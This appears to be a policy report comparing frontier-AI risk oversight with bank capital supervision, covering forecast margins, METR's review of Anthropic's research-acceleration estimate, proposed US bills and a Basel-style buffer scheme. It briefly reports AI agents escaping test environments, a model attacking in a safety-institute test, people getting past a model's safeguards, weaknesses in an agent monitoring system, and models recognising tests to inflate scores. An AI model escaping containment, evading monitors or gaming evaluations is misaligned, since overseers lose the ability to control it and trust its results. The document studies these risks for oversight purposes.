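| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% | +1.03 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +0.57 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | −0.55 |

Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will solve 50 percent of the tasks in a hacking test, and its framework requires stronger safeguards at 60 percent. The developer has to decide whether to start building those safeguards now.

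| Margin | Adjusted forecast | Should the developer start now? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | No |
| Average past miss, +0.27 | 57% | No |
| Largest past miss, +1.03 | 74% | Yes |
| Upper 95% limit for the next miss, +2.06 | 89% | Yes |

The last row assumes that the misses follow a normal distribution and allows for the uncertainty in estimating that distribution from only four results. The resulting limit is so high that almost any forecast would trigger the safeguards. Using the largest past miss as the margin is a reasonable compromise, although the miss on a typical next test would still have a one-in-five chance of being larger. The EU Code points towards roughly this kind of margin when it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

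The four results are less independent than they look, because they all come from the same year and largely the same few companies. Like borrowers in one economy, they are exposed to the same shocks, so a burst of progress in 2025 would have pushed all four up. The developer would learn more from tests in four different years.

A margin can also be a length of time, which matters because safeguards take time to build. The virology forecast was wrong by more than five years. A developer that used that error as its margin would prepare now for any dangerous capability that experts expect within five years. This is a strict rule based on one very bad forecast, but AI has also progressed faster than more recent forecasts predicted.

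In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert predicted an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, meaning that an AI model would complete 80 percent of software tasks that take a human expert that long. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) notes that on May 8 METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Measured in doublings, almost 90 percent of the growth that experts had expected over eight months had appeared in 18 days. A METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that predictions she made on January 14 already seemed much too conservative by the following month.

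Saturated tests also make this record look better than it should, because they can't show that a forecast was too low. Even METR's enlarged task set has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Even so, capability margins are the part of the problem that developers can calibrate. Developers forecast capabilities often, results arrive within months, and outsiders can score the forecasts. A developer that published a forecast before testing each model would have perhaps ten or twenty forecast errors on record within a few years.

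### Incidents as a second source of outcomes

Incidents provide outcomes that forecasts of test scores can't, because they show what models and safeguards do outside a planned measurement. Incidents in 2026 included the UK institute's July test, the escapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents from test environments, and the Amazon researchers' bypass of some of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Outside reviews can serve a similar purpose. METR, for example, found that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

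For a rare failure, one event in n runs raises the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the observed rate from zero to 1/n. In Pluto and Tasche's portfolio of 800 borrowers, three defaults raise the bound for the whole portfolio from 0.37 to 0.97 percent, assuming independence. Salako and Zhao found that confidence in a system is very sensitive to failures, and that each additional one requires significantly more testing to support the same claim.

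To use an incident this way, a developer needs to know n, the number of similar runs. One attack in 100 runs calls for a very different margin than one in 100,000, and a disclosure that describes only the attack doesn't show which rate applies. Testers can replay the scenario, as the UK institute did, count how often the model attacks, and compare that rate with the one the developer had assumed. However, the model may recognize the replay as a test, and the original incident was less affected by this problem only if the model believed the situation was real.

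The conditions of an incident also limit what it can be used to calibrate. The July test ran without the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so it is evidence of what the model tends to do, but not of how often a customer's copy would do it. The Fable 5 case showed that skilled people could get past certain filters, which helps set a margin on the filters' failure rate, but it showed little about how many real attackers would try. Developers that monitor their agents closely will also find more incidents, so a margin that simply rose with the number reported would penalise the more careful companies.

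Incidents therefore provide evidence about the early links in a chain of events. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if an agent attempts something harmful, monitoring misses it, containment fails, and the result is a disaster rather than a nuisance. Incidents and replays might pin down each of the first three probabilities to within a factor of two. If the fourth is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, and the errors are independent, the overall estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1,100. Knowing the first three probabilities exactly would only reduce that to 1,000.

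### Why the catastrophe estimate stays almost uncalibrated

People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for only about four years, since late 2022, without a catastrophe. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound on the annual probability of a catastrophe is 53 percent at 95 percent confidence and 16 percent at 50 percent confidence. Counting each conversation as a trial would give a tiny bound, but only for ordinary conversations, where no one expects a catastrophe to begin. The models have also changed so much that the early years are weak evidence about the present ones.

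Expert judgement has to fill the gap, and it varies widely. The survey about the laboratory trial asked forecasters for the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. In the first round, a quarter of them put it at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. When the forecasters learned how few novices had succeeded in the trial, the median fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues found that the range narrowed noticeably after participants saw the results and one another's forecasts. That agreement may reflect better information or mutual influence, and the forecasts have not been checked against an actual outbreak.

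A regulator could give more weight to the judgement of people who had done well on questions with known answers, much as a bank's supervisor trusts a model that has passed its backtests. The 2022 tournament can be used to check this idea, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks to humanity. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

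## METR's review of Anthropic's estimate of faster AI research

Outsiders can check a developer's estimate of how fast its models are improving if the developer shows them the data, but nobody can yet check its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, which had read a fuller private version of the report, concluded in November that the public version understated the acceleration. This is the closest an outside evaluator has come to acting like a bank supervisor who finds a bank's own risk estimate too low. A supervisor would then have raised the bank's capital requirement, but METR could only publish its finding.

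The pace of AI research determines how long a margin such as Anthropic's old sixfold buffer lasts. The company's scaling policy now has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

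### An estimate just under two

In its previous risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

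Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August 14 covers the company's models up to July 15. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its best tests had saturated. The public version of Anthropic's report described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

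*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97x. It suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

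A figure of 1.97 is 1.5 percent below the threshold, so even a 2 percent margin would have put Anthropic over it. The rule Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 would have done the same, because a company that finds it plausible that it has crossed a threshold can't rule out having crossed it. Readers of the public report had no way to know how close the company was to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A bank examiner can similarly find that a bank is solvent but that its model gives figures that are too low.

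That same week Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files with US securities regulators before going public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, compared METR's findings with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10 Anthropic amended the S-1 to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

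The policy counts an expected doubling the same as an observed one. This is more cautious than waiting for an observed doubling, because it can trigger the threshold before the acceleration happens. But it also meant that Anthropic did not have to concede METR's point about the present.

Anthropic and METR may also disagree partly because they use different baselines. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, while METR compares it with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If progress in the fastest earlier period was 20 percent faster than METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 times by METR's measure would be about 1.6 times by the policy's.

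### How METR measured the pace

METR published its own measurement the same day, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

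The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast the index rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by the day most employees gained access to them. The index rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period.

The unreleased models were important to this result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the data from public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying pace. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible.

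| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers | 1.4x |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the alternatives in the second row fit the data about equally well, so the evidence doesn't exclude them. A regulator that acted on the worst case among them would plan for 2.9x. If the earlier pace was the 35x a year that Anthropic once estimated, a sixfold buffer would last about two months. METR suggested that the figure in the third row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because the company tunes its models to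 benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. If the pace rose to 1.9x, an 80 percent share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7x. Whether that satisfies the policy's second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly".

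Other indicators gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

Cotra explains how researchers could be 10 times faster while models improve only twice as fast. Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better methods, and AI has sped up only the methods. Anthropic's 2025 estimates are 4.2x a year for compute and 8.4x for methods. At those rates, doubling the overall pace would require methods to improve about 2.7 times as fast, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.

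Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which means the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods. A 2.7-fold speed-up in methods therefore requires about a 7-fold speed-up in labour. She raises the figure to roughly 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model is simple and its inputs are uncertain, and METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Even so, an examiner has to specify which quantity a threshold refers to, because honest measures of the same company range from 1.4 to 12.

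### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's work, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on them. The withheld material METR listed includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

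Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark index but little of the evidence that persuaded METR most. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most worrying result in the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic also redacted forecasts, the kind of evidence that would support its November 10 statement. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

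Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This argument is self-serving, but it has some merit, because a description of how Anthropic doubled its pace could help a less careful company do the same.

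Bank supervisors also keep most of what they learn about a bank confidential. This does less harm in banking, because the examiners who see the evidence can act on it. METR can influence Anthropic mainly by persuading the public, which can't see the evidence. Mowshowitz therefore supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let people with legal power see the full report.

### Examiners inside the company

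On October 15, while METR's work was under way, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* a new arrangement that gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners, whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

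The new terms are a clear improvement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the old terms, with no evidence beyond Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR began the acceleration study in August, so the heavy redactions in November don't show how narrow future redactions will be.

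In mid-November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR took precautions to remain independent. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it does not need fees from AI companies.

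METR's review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic could decline individual requests, whereas a bank has to give its examiners the records they ask for. Midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

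### From a finding to a capital charge

A supervisory add-on starts when examiners find a flaw in a bank's model. Suppose that a model assigns €10 billion of risk-weighted assets to a bank's loans to small firms, and examiners discover that the bank left out the defaults of a lender it had taken over. The supervisor sets a deadline for repairing the model and, until then, requires the bank to raise the result by 12 percent, to €11.2 billion. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank needs an extra €96 million of capital, which costs about €6.7 million a year at the earlier figure of 7 cents per euro. The bank can keep lending while it rebuilds the model, and the supervisor removes the add-on after checking the work.

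The European Central Bank applied this kind of scrutiny on a large scale in its targeted review of internal models, which ended in 2021 after 200 investigations at 65 banks. The banks had built the models and their supervisors had approved them, but the review still found errors, and the ECB reported that correcting them raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12 percent. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, that increase requires about €22 billion of capital.

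METR could do the first part of this work. It had the private report, recalculated one of Anthropic's indicators and explained why it disagreed with the public wording. But it had no authority to make Anthropic correct the August report, lower its alarm level or hold back a model. The European Commission has legal powers over Anthropic's models in the EU, but it cannot set the size of a margin under the Code of Practice.

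Even an evaluator with legal authority would have no unit for the add-on. The ECB can turn a flaw in a bank's model into euros because the model produces an amount that determines the bank's required capital. METR found that Anthropic's pace was about 2 instead of a little less than 2. No formula converts that difference into extra security staff, a stricter filter or a sum of money.

An add-on also needs a rule for when to lift it. In October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this. A bank's supervisor would keep the add-on in place until its own examiners had confirmed the fixes.

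A flaw that Anthropic reported in August shows why confirmation matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that some of the company's safeguards against biological weapons were inactive from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap began in the same month that Anthropic activated its level 3 protections, and the company did not notice it for eleven months. Anthropic then retroactively worsened its risk rating, according to ai.rud.is. Any estimate that counted on those filters during that time was too low, and nobody had allowed for the error.

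### What an add-on could look like

The devices in this table are invented for illustration. They would apply if an examiner with legal authority found that a developer had understated how much AI was speeding up its research.

| Add-on | Example | When the examiner would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier alarm level | The threshold for accelerated research falls from 2x to 1.3x | After the developer's estimates match outside measurements in two successive reports |
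| Delay | Staff wait four weeks before using a new model for research | After the developer has finished the safety tests that it skipped or rushed |
| More monitoring | People review 2 percent of the work of internal AI agents instead of 1 percent | After the examiner has tested the repaired monitoring system |

The 1.3x figure comes from METR's range. METR's highest estimate, 2.9x, is about 1.5 times its main estimate of 1.9x, and dividing the threshold of 2 by 1.5 gives 1.3. Anthropic would already have passed that level, since according to Mowshowitz it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. An alarm at 1.3x would go off earlier, but also more often for changes that turned out to be harmless.

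Of the three, the delay is most like a capital charge, because time can serve as a common unit. In a four-week wait, the developer loses four weeks of whatever benefit the new model would bring to its research. The more the model would help, the more the developer loses, even if nobody can measure the benefit exactly. The wait also gives safety staff more time to test the model. Unlike capital, it can't make up for any damage the model does later.

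Extra monitoring is easier to impose, but it is harder to decide how much to require. Doubling the share of work that people review doubles the chance of noticing a single random incident, from 1 to 2 percent in the example. This helps little if a model misbehaves once, and much more if it misbehaves hundreds of times. An examiner would need to know which kind of failure the developer had underestimated.

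### What the US bills would let a regulator do

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by December 4, 2026, and none is law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

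- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have no federal minimum to raise for a developer whose estimates it distrusted.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A release rule would miss much of the problem that METR studied, because Anthropic's staff use models for research before the public gets them, and some never reach the public.
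- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. Its evaluators would have the government's authority, which METR's staff lack, and a limit on growth could be mild or severe depending on what they found. The limit would also apply to the quantity that Anthropic and METR disagreed about. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and at METR's central estimate, 18 months now bring about as much progress as three years did before.

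None of the three, as Transformer describes them, includes a scale that links the size of a restriction to the size of the error in a developer's estimate, or a rule for lifting the restriction once the developer fixes the error. Their shared power to block a dangerous model is too blunt for a finding like METR's. A regulator could hardly block the July models after its own evaluators had agreed they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it might reasonably have required a lower alarm level.

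Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make such a step even harder. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. According to The Next Web, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evidence that a developer had merely underestimated the speed of its own research would fall far short of that test.

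### The case against discretionary add-ons

Banks have long complained that supervisors set add-ons by judgement, so a bank can't fully predict its requirement or tell whether a competitor with similar flaws got a smaller one. Discretion can also make supervisors too lenient. The European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that the ECB had not raised requirements proportionately for banks with higher risks. An AI regulator would face companies with great political influence and have far less data to defend its decisions.

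Uneven treatment could be worse in AI at first. Anthropic is the only company for which METR has published such a detailed assessment of research speed, so an add-on based on it would penalise the company that gave examiners access and spare those that did not. Developers would quickly learn to refuse access or show examiners less. Anthropic's private report was franker than its public one, and a company that expected a penalty might make its private report as guarded as its public one.

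Defenders of discretion can reply that a formula catches only the errors its designers foresaw. No formula would have detected that Anthropic's public wording was firmer than its private estimate, because someone had to read both. A fixed multiplier also treats careful and careless developers alike. Danielsson and colleagues made the same complaint about the factor of three applied to banks.

Much of the unfairness comes from voluntary access rather than discretion. If the law gave examiners the same access to every leading developer, a company would no longer be singled out for penalties because it was open. To reduce secrecy, an AI regulator could publish the size of each add-on and the type of flaw behind it without revealing how a company trains its models. In 2020 the ECB began publishing the extra requirements it sets for individual banks, and a bank can ask for a review of its requirement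 or challenge it in court.

The critics' best point is that an examiner may be wrong, as METR might be if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. This is a reason to keep add-ons small and temporary. If a regulator could delay a model by at most four weeks, and that power expired after six months unless the regulator gave new reasons, a mistaken finding would do the developer little harm.

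## A Basel-style buffer scheme for AI models used inside laboratories

METR could report that Anthropic had understated the speed-up in its research, but nobody had a formula for turning that finding into a stricter requirement. Pranav Mehta proposed one in a 2026 paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The paper is probably the most explicit attempt so far to carry bank capital rules over to AI. It gives each mechanism in the Basel III framework a counterpart for AI models that laboratories use in their own research, testing and production work.

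The scheme has two layers. In the first, laboratories report dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which passes each report to specialists who can prepare a defence. Mehta suggests that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, should receive the reports, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation should do the technical evaluation. The second layer uses three measurements of a model to set the required controls, much as a bank's risk-weighted assets determine how much capital it must hold.

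### Three measures and a hypothetical model

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) estimates how far the damage could spread if a model went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the model's effective compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. A is its autonomy, on a scale where the most autonomous model in the sector scores 1. R is its reach, or how many people and systems it touches. ECAR is an index whose values are meaningful only when compared with each other. Although its name resembles value-at-risk, it is not a percentile of any loss distribution.

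Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the time people have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses. Hours count for less if the tester depends on the laboratory or has limited access to the model. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) measures how stable the model's safe behaviour is across a standing set of tests.

Mehta applies all three to a hypothetical Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one laboratory. It has many tools, keeps a memory and can work on long tasks, but it can't release code on its own, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only staff use it, which would normally mean a very low reach. However, it can write to the automated system that tests and assembles the company's code, and production systems depend on that, so Mehta sets its reach at 0.15. With 3×10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute, the best estimate is

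3×10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15×10²⁵.

The top tier of controls begins at 5×10²⁵, so this figure would place Model X below it. But the scheme uses the cautious end of each range. Autonomy could be from 0.55 to 0.85 and reach from 0.10 to 0.25. The upper values give about 6.4×10²⁵, which places Model X in the top tier.

The red-team record looks thorough until the weights apply.

| Testers | Raw hours | Weight for independence | Weight for access | Hours that count |
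|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team, with full access | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors, who can fine-tune the model | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute, using an interface with raised limits | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The floor for a top-tier model is 1,000 weighted hours, so Model X falls well short. Its robustness score is 0.62 against a floor of 0.75, because it refuses harmful requests reliably in simple tests but less reliably during long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. Failing all three measures brings four controls:

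- The model may write to the outside world only through an approved list of channels.
- It loses its access to the code system until an independent auditor has checked it.
- The laboratory may not give it more users or more tools.
- Independent evaluators must test it before anyone reconsiders its tier, which also adds to its weighted hours.

Most of these controls limit exposure and reduce the laboratory's productivity. They also give the laboratory more time to respond, but they set aside no money to cover damage. The paper could have said more about how they differ from the bank rule that Mehta borrows. A bank that dips into its countercyclical buffer faces limits on payouts to shareholders, and the Basel Committee stresses in *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* that these limits do not affect the bank's operations. Mehta's controls restrict operations but not payouts. That is probably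 the right choice for a dangerous model, but it makes every error in the three measures more disruptive for the laboratory.

### The price of saying little

The scheme's most attractive feature is its treatment of secrecy. When a laboratory reveals little about a model, evaluators are less sure of its autonomy and reach, so the ranges widen and the cautious figure rises. METR could only work around Anthropic's redactions, but under Mehta's rule an evaluator in the same position would give the model a higher score.

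The arithmetic in the example doesn't quite support Mehta's claim that the laboratory's partial disclosure of the tools Model X can use pushes the model into the strictest tier.

| Autonomy | Reach | ECAR | In the top tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (best estimate) | 0.15 (best estimate) | 3.15×10²⁵ | No |
| 0.85 (upper end) | 0.15 (best estimate) | 3.8×10²⁵ | No |
| 0.70 (best estimate) | 0.25 (upper end) | 5.25×10²⁵ | Yes |
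| 0.85 (upper end) | 0.25 (upper end) | 6.4×10²⁵ | Yes |

If the laboratory described every tool and the evaluators settled on an autonomy of exactly 0.70, Model X would still be in the top tier because its reach is uncertain. To move it to a lower tier, the laboratory would also have to show that the model's reach was below about 0.24. Disclosure can therefore lower a model's tier under this rule, but describing the tools would not be enough here.

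Taking the upper end of both ranges at once also stacks one margin on another, which greatly inflated the cyberattack estimates. The effect is small here because only two factors have ranges. If their errors are independent, the combined upper figure would be about 5.4×10²⁵, so stacking adds about 17 percent and does not change the verdict. The example gives no range for effective compute, although part of that figure is an estimate of the gains from better methods. If the true value were 60 percent higher, even the best estimate for Model X would exceed the threshold.

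A more serious weakness is that the penalty for secrecy works only if the evaluators' range includes the model's true reach. Suppose the true reach of Model X is 0.40, because its code ends up in products that the evaluators don't know about. If the laboratory keeps quiet, the score is 6.4×10²⁵. If it discloses the model's full reach, the score rises to about 10²⁶, so the laboratory benefits from secrecy. The usual remedy is to assume the worst about anything the laboratory leaves out, which would mean setting the upper end of reach at 1 until the laboratory proves otherwise. That would be harsh, but a laboratory could lower the figure by opening its records.

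### Hours without findings

The hour count gives laboratories a good incentive to grant the most independent testers full access. Model X is 412 weighted hours short. Closing the gap would take about 1,370 more hours from the laboratory's own team or about 840 from the contractors. If the laboratory gave the safety institute the same full access as its own staff, the institute's existing 80 hours would count in full, and another 364 from the institute would close the gap.

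However, testing hours measure effort, not what testers find. A team that finds twelve ways past a model's safeguards in 1,000 hours earns the same credit as a team that finds none. A short test by experts, like the UK institute's on Claude Fable 5, can also reveal more than many hours of testing by less skilled people. And a minimum number of hours would mean very little if a laboratory could count hours worked by AI agents, since it could run thousands of them overnight. A better measure would track how often testers find new weaknesses. If they found ten flaws in the first 300 hours and none in the last 300, further testing is bringing diminishing returns, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know.

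The robustness score has to make up for this, but a single average does so poorly. A model that scored 0.95 on simple prompts and 0.29 on long tasks would average 0.62, the same as Model X. A model that scored 0.62 on both would have the same average, but the first would be much more dangerous as an agent. A model that recognises the standing tests could also inflate its score.

Compute has the opposite fault, because it can dominate the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk" and argues that it should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, but ECAR uses it as a multiplier. A model trained with 3×10²⁵ FLOP would score only 3×10²⁵ even if it were the most autonomous in the sector and had the widest possible reach. That is below the top tier and less than half the cautious score of Model X, which 400 researchers use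 in one building. Smaller models that learn from larger ones would always benefit from this reliance on compute.

### When the rest of the sector moves

Because A is relative to the frontier, a model's score can fall when nothing about the model has changed. If the leading model a year from now is twice as autonomous as today's, and the scale is proportional, the upper end of Model X's range for autonomy drops from 0.85 to about 0.43, and its cautious ECAR drops from 6.4×10²⁵ to 3.2×10²⁵. Model X then leaves the top tier and its controls could be removed, even though it is as capable as before.

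The same design does not capture a surge that all laboratories share. If every leading model becomes twice as autonomous, each keeps its old score, and ECAR rises only as much as compute grows.

Bank regulation offers a useful precedent for this choice between a relative and a fixed scale. US rules require the eight largest and most connected American banks to hold extra capital, and they score each bank in two ways. One method divides the bank's figures, such as its size and its links to other financial firms, by worldwide totals. The other mostly multiplies them by coefficients fixed since 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) reports that between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the eight banks' relative scores fell by 3 percent in total while their fixed-scale scores rose by 18 percent.

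The Federal Reserve decided that the fixed scale was misleading, because a bank that grows no faster than the economy poses no greater threat to it. In March 2026 it proposed dividing the fixed coefficients by 1.2 and adjusting them every year for economic growth. Banks then lobbied over the scale. In *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal*, the Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest US banks, asks for the coefficients to reflect all of the economy's 91 percent growth since 2012, which would cut the scores much further.

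For AI, the argument favours a fixed scale. A bank's importance is relative to the system around it, but whether a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't depend on how capable other models are. Better defences might justify a looser scale over time, and a regulator could allow for that openly, but the sector's progress alone does not justify one. So autonomy needs a fixed unit, such as METR's time horizon. If the scale used hours instead of a share of the frontier, Model X would keep its score and a sector-wide surge would show up. The drawback is that someone would have to revise the tiers regularly and resist pressure to loosen them too much. At the 35-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Anthropic estimated, a laboratory's new models would move from 3.15×10²⁵ to the top tier in about seven weeks even with A and R unchanged.

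### A buffer that rises in a boom

Mehta also wants the requirements for the whole sector to tighten when capabilities surge and relax when progress slows. This proposal follows the countercyclical capital buffer, which regulators introduced after the financial crisis. National authorities track the borrowing gap, which is how far total private borrowing, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) lets them set an extra requirement of between zero and 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. They must announce an increase up to twelve months ahead, but a cut takes effect at once. The borrowing gap is only a guide, and the Committee concedes that it "does not always work well". Authorities must publish it and explain how they used it.

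Mehta's counterpart to the borrowing gap is a Capability Surge Index. It draws on the leading laboratories' combined ECAR and two faster signals: how often models cross danger thresholds that the laboratories declared in advance, and how steeply scores are rising on standard tests for agents. The coordinator would publish the index and have to respond with a reasoned decision, but would keep the final say. The two faster signals are essential because a relative autonomy scale hides a surge shared across laboratories.

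One of two important differences from banking is the evidence for the indicator. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* defends the borrowing gap as a robust single indicator across many countries and past crises, while granting that many criticisms have merit. The surge index can't be tested against past AI catastrophes because there haven't been any. As a start, a regulator could check whether the index had risen before serious incidents.

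The two buffers also differ in when they are released. A bank builds its buffer in good times and uses it up in bad ones, when regulators lower the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. Nobody would want to relax the controls on AI models in the middle of an AI disaster. Mehta's buffer would relax in a plateau instead, so only the tightening half of the bank mechanism carries over. Mehta includes a way to relax the buffer because rules that visibly loosen when the danger eases are more likely to survive a change of government than rules that only tighten.

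Banking experience since 2010 suggests keeping the buffer above zero even in normal times. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024) reports that at least 17 jurisdictions do this or are about to, at target rates of 0.5 to 2 percent. One reason is that authorities doubt they can spot a dangerous build-up of risk in time. The Bank of England calculated that in 2007 British banks would have needed a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percent, above the standard range, to absorb their losses without severely restricting lending. It has also released the buffer after shocks it couldn't have foreseen, such as the Covid-19 pandemic. The Federal Reserve (2020), however, voted that December to leave the American buffer at zero.

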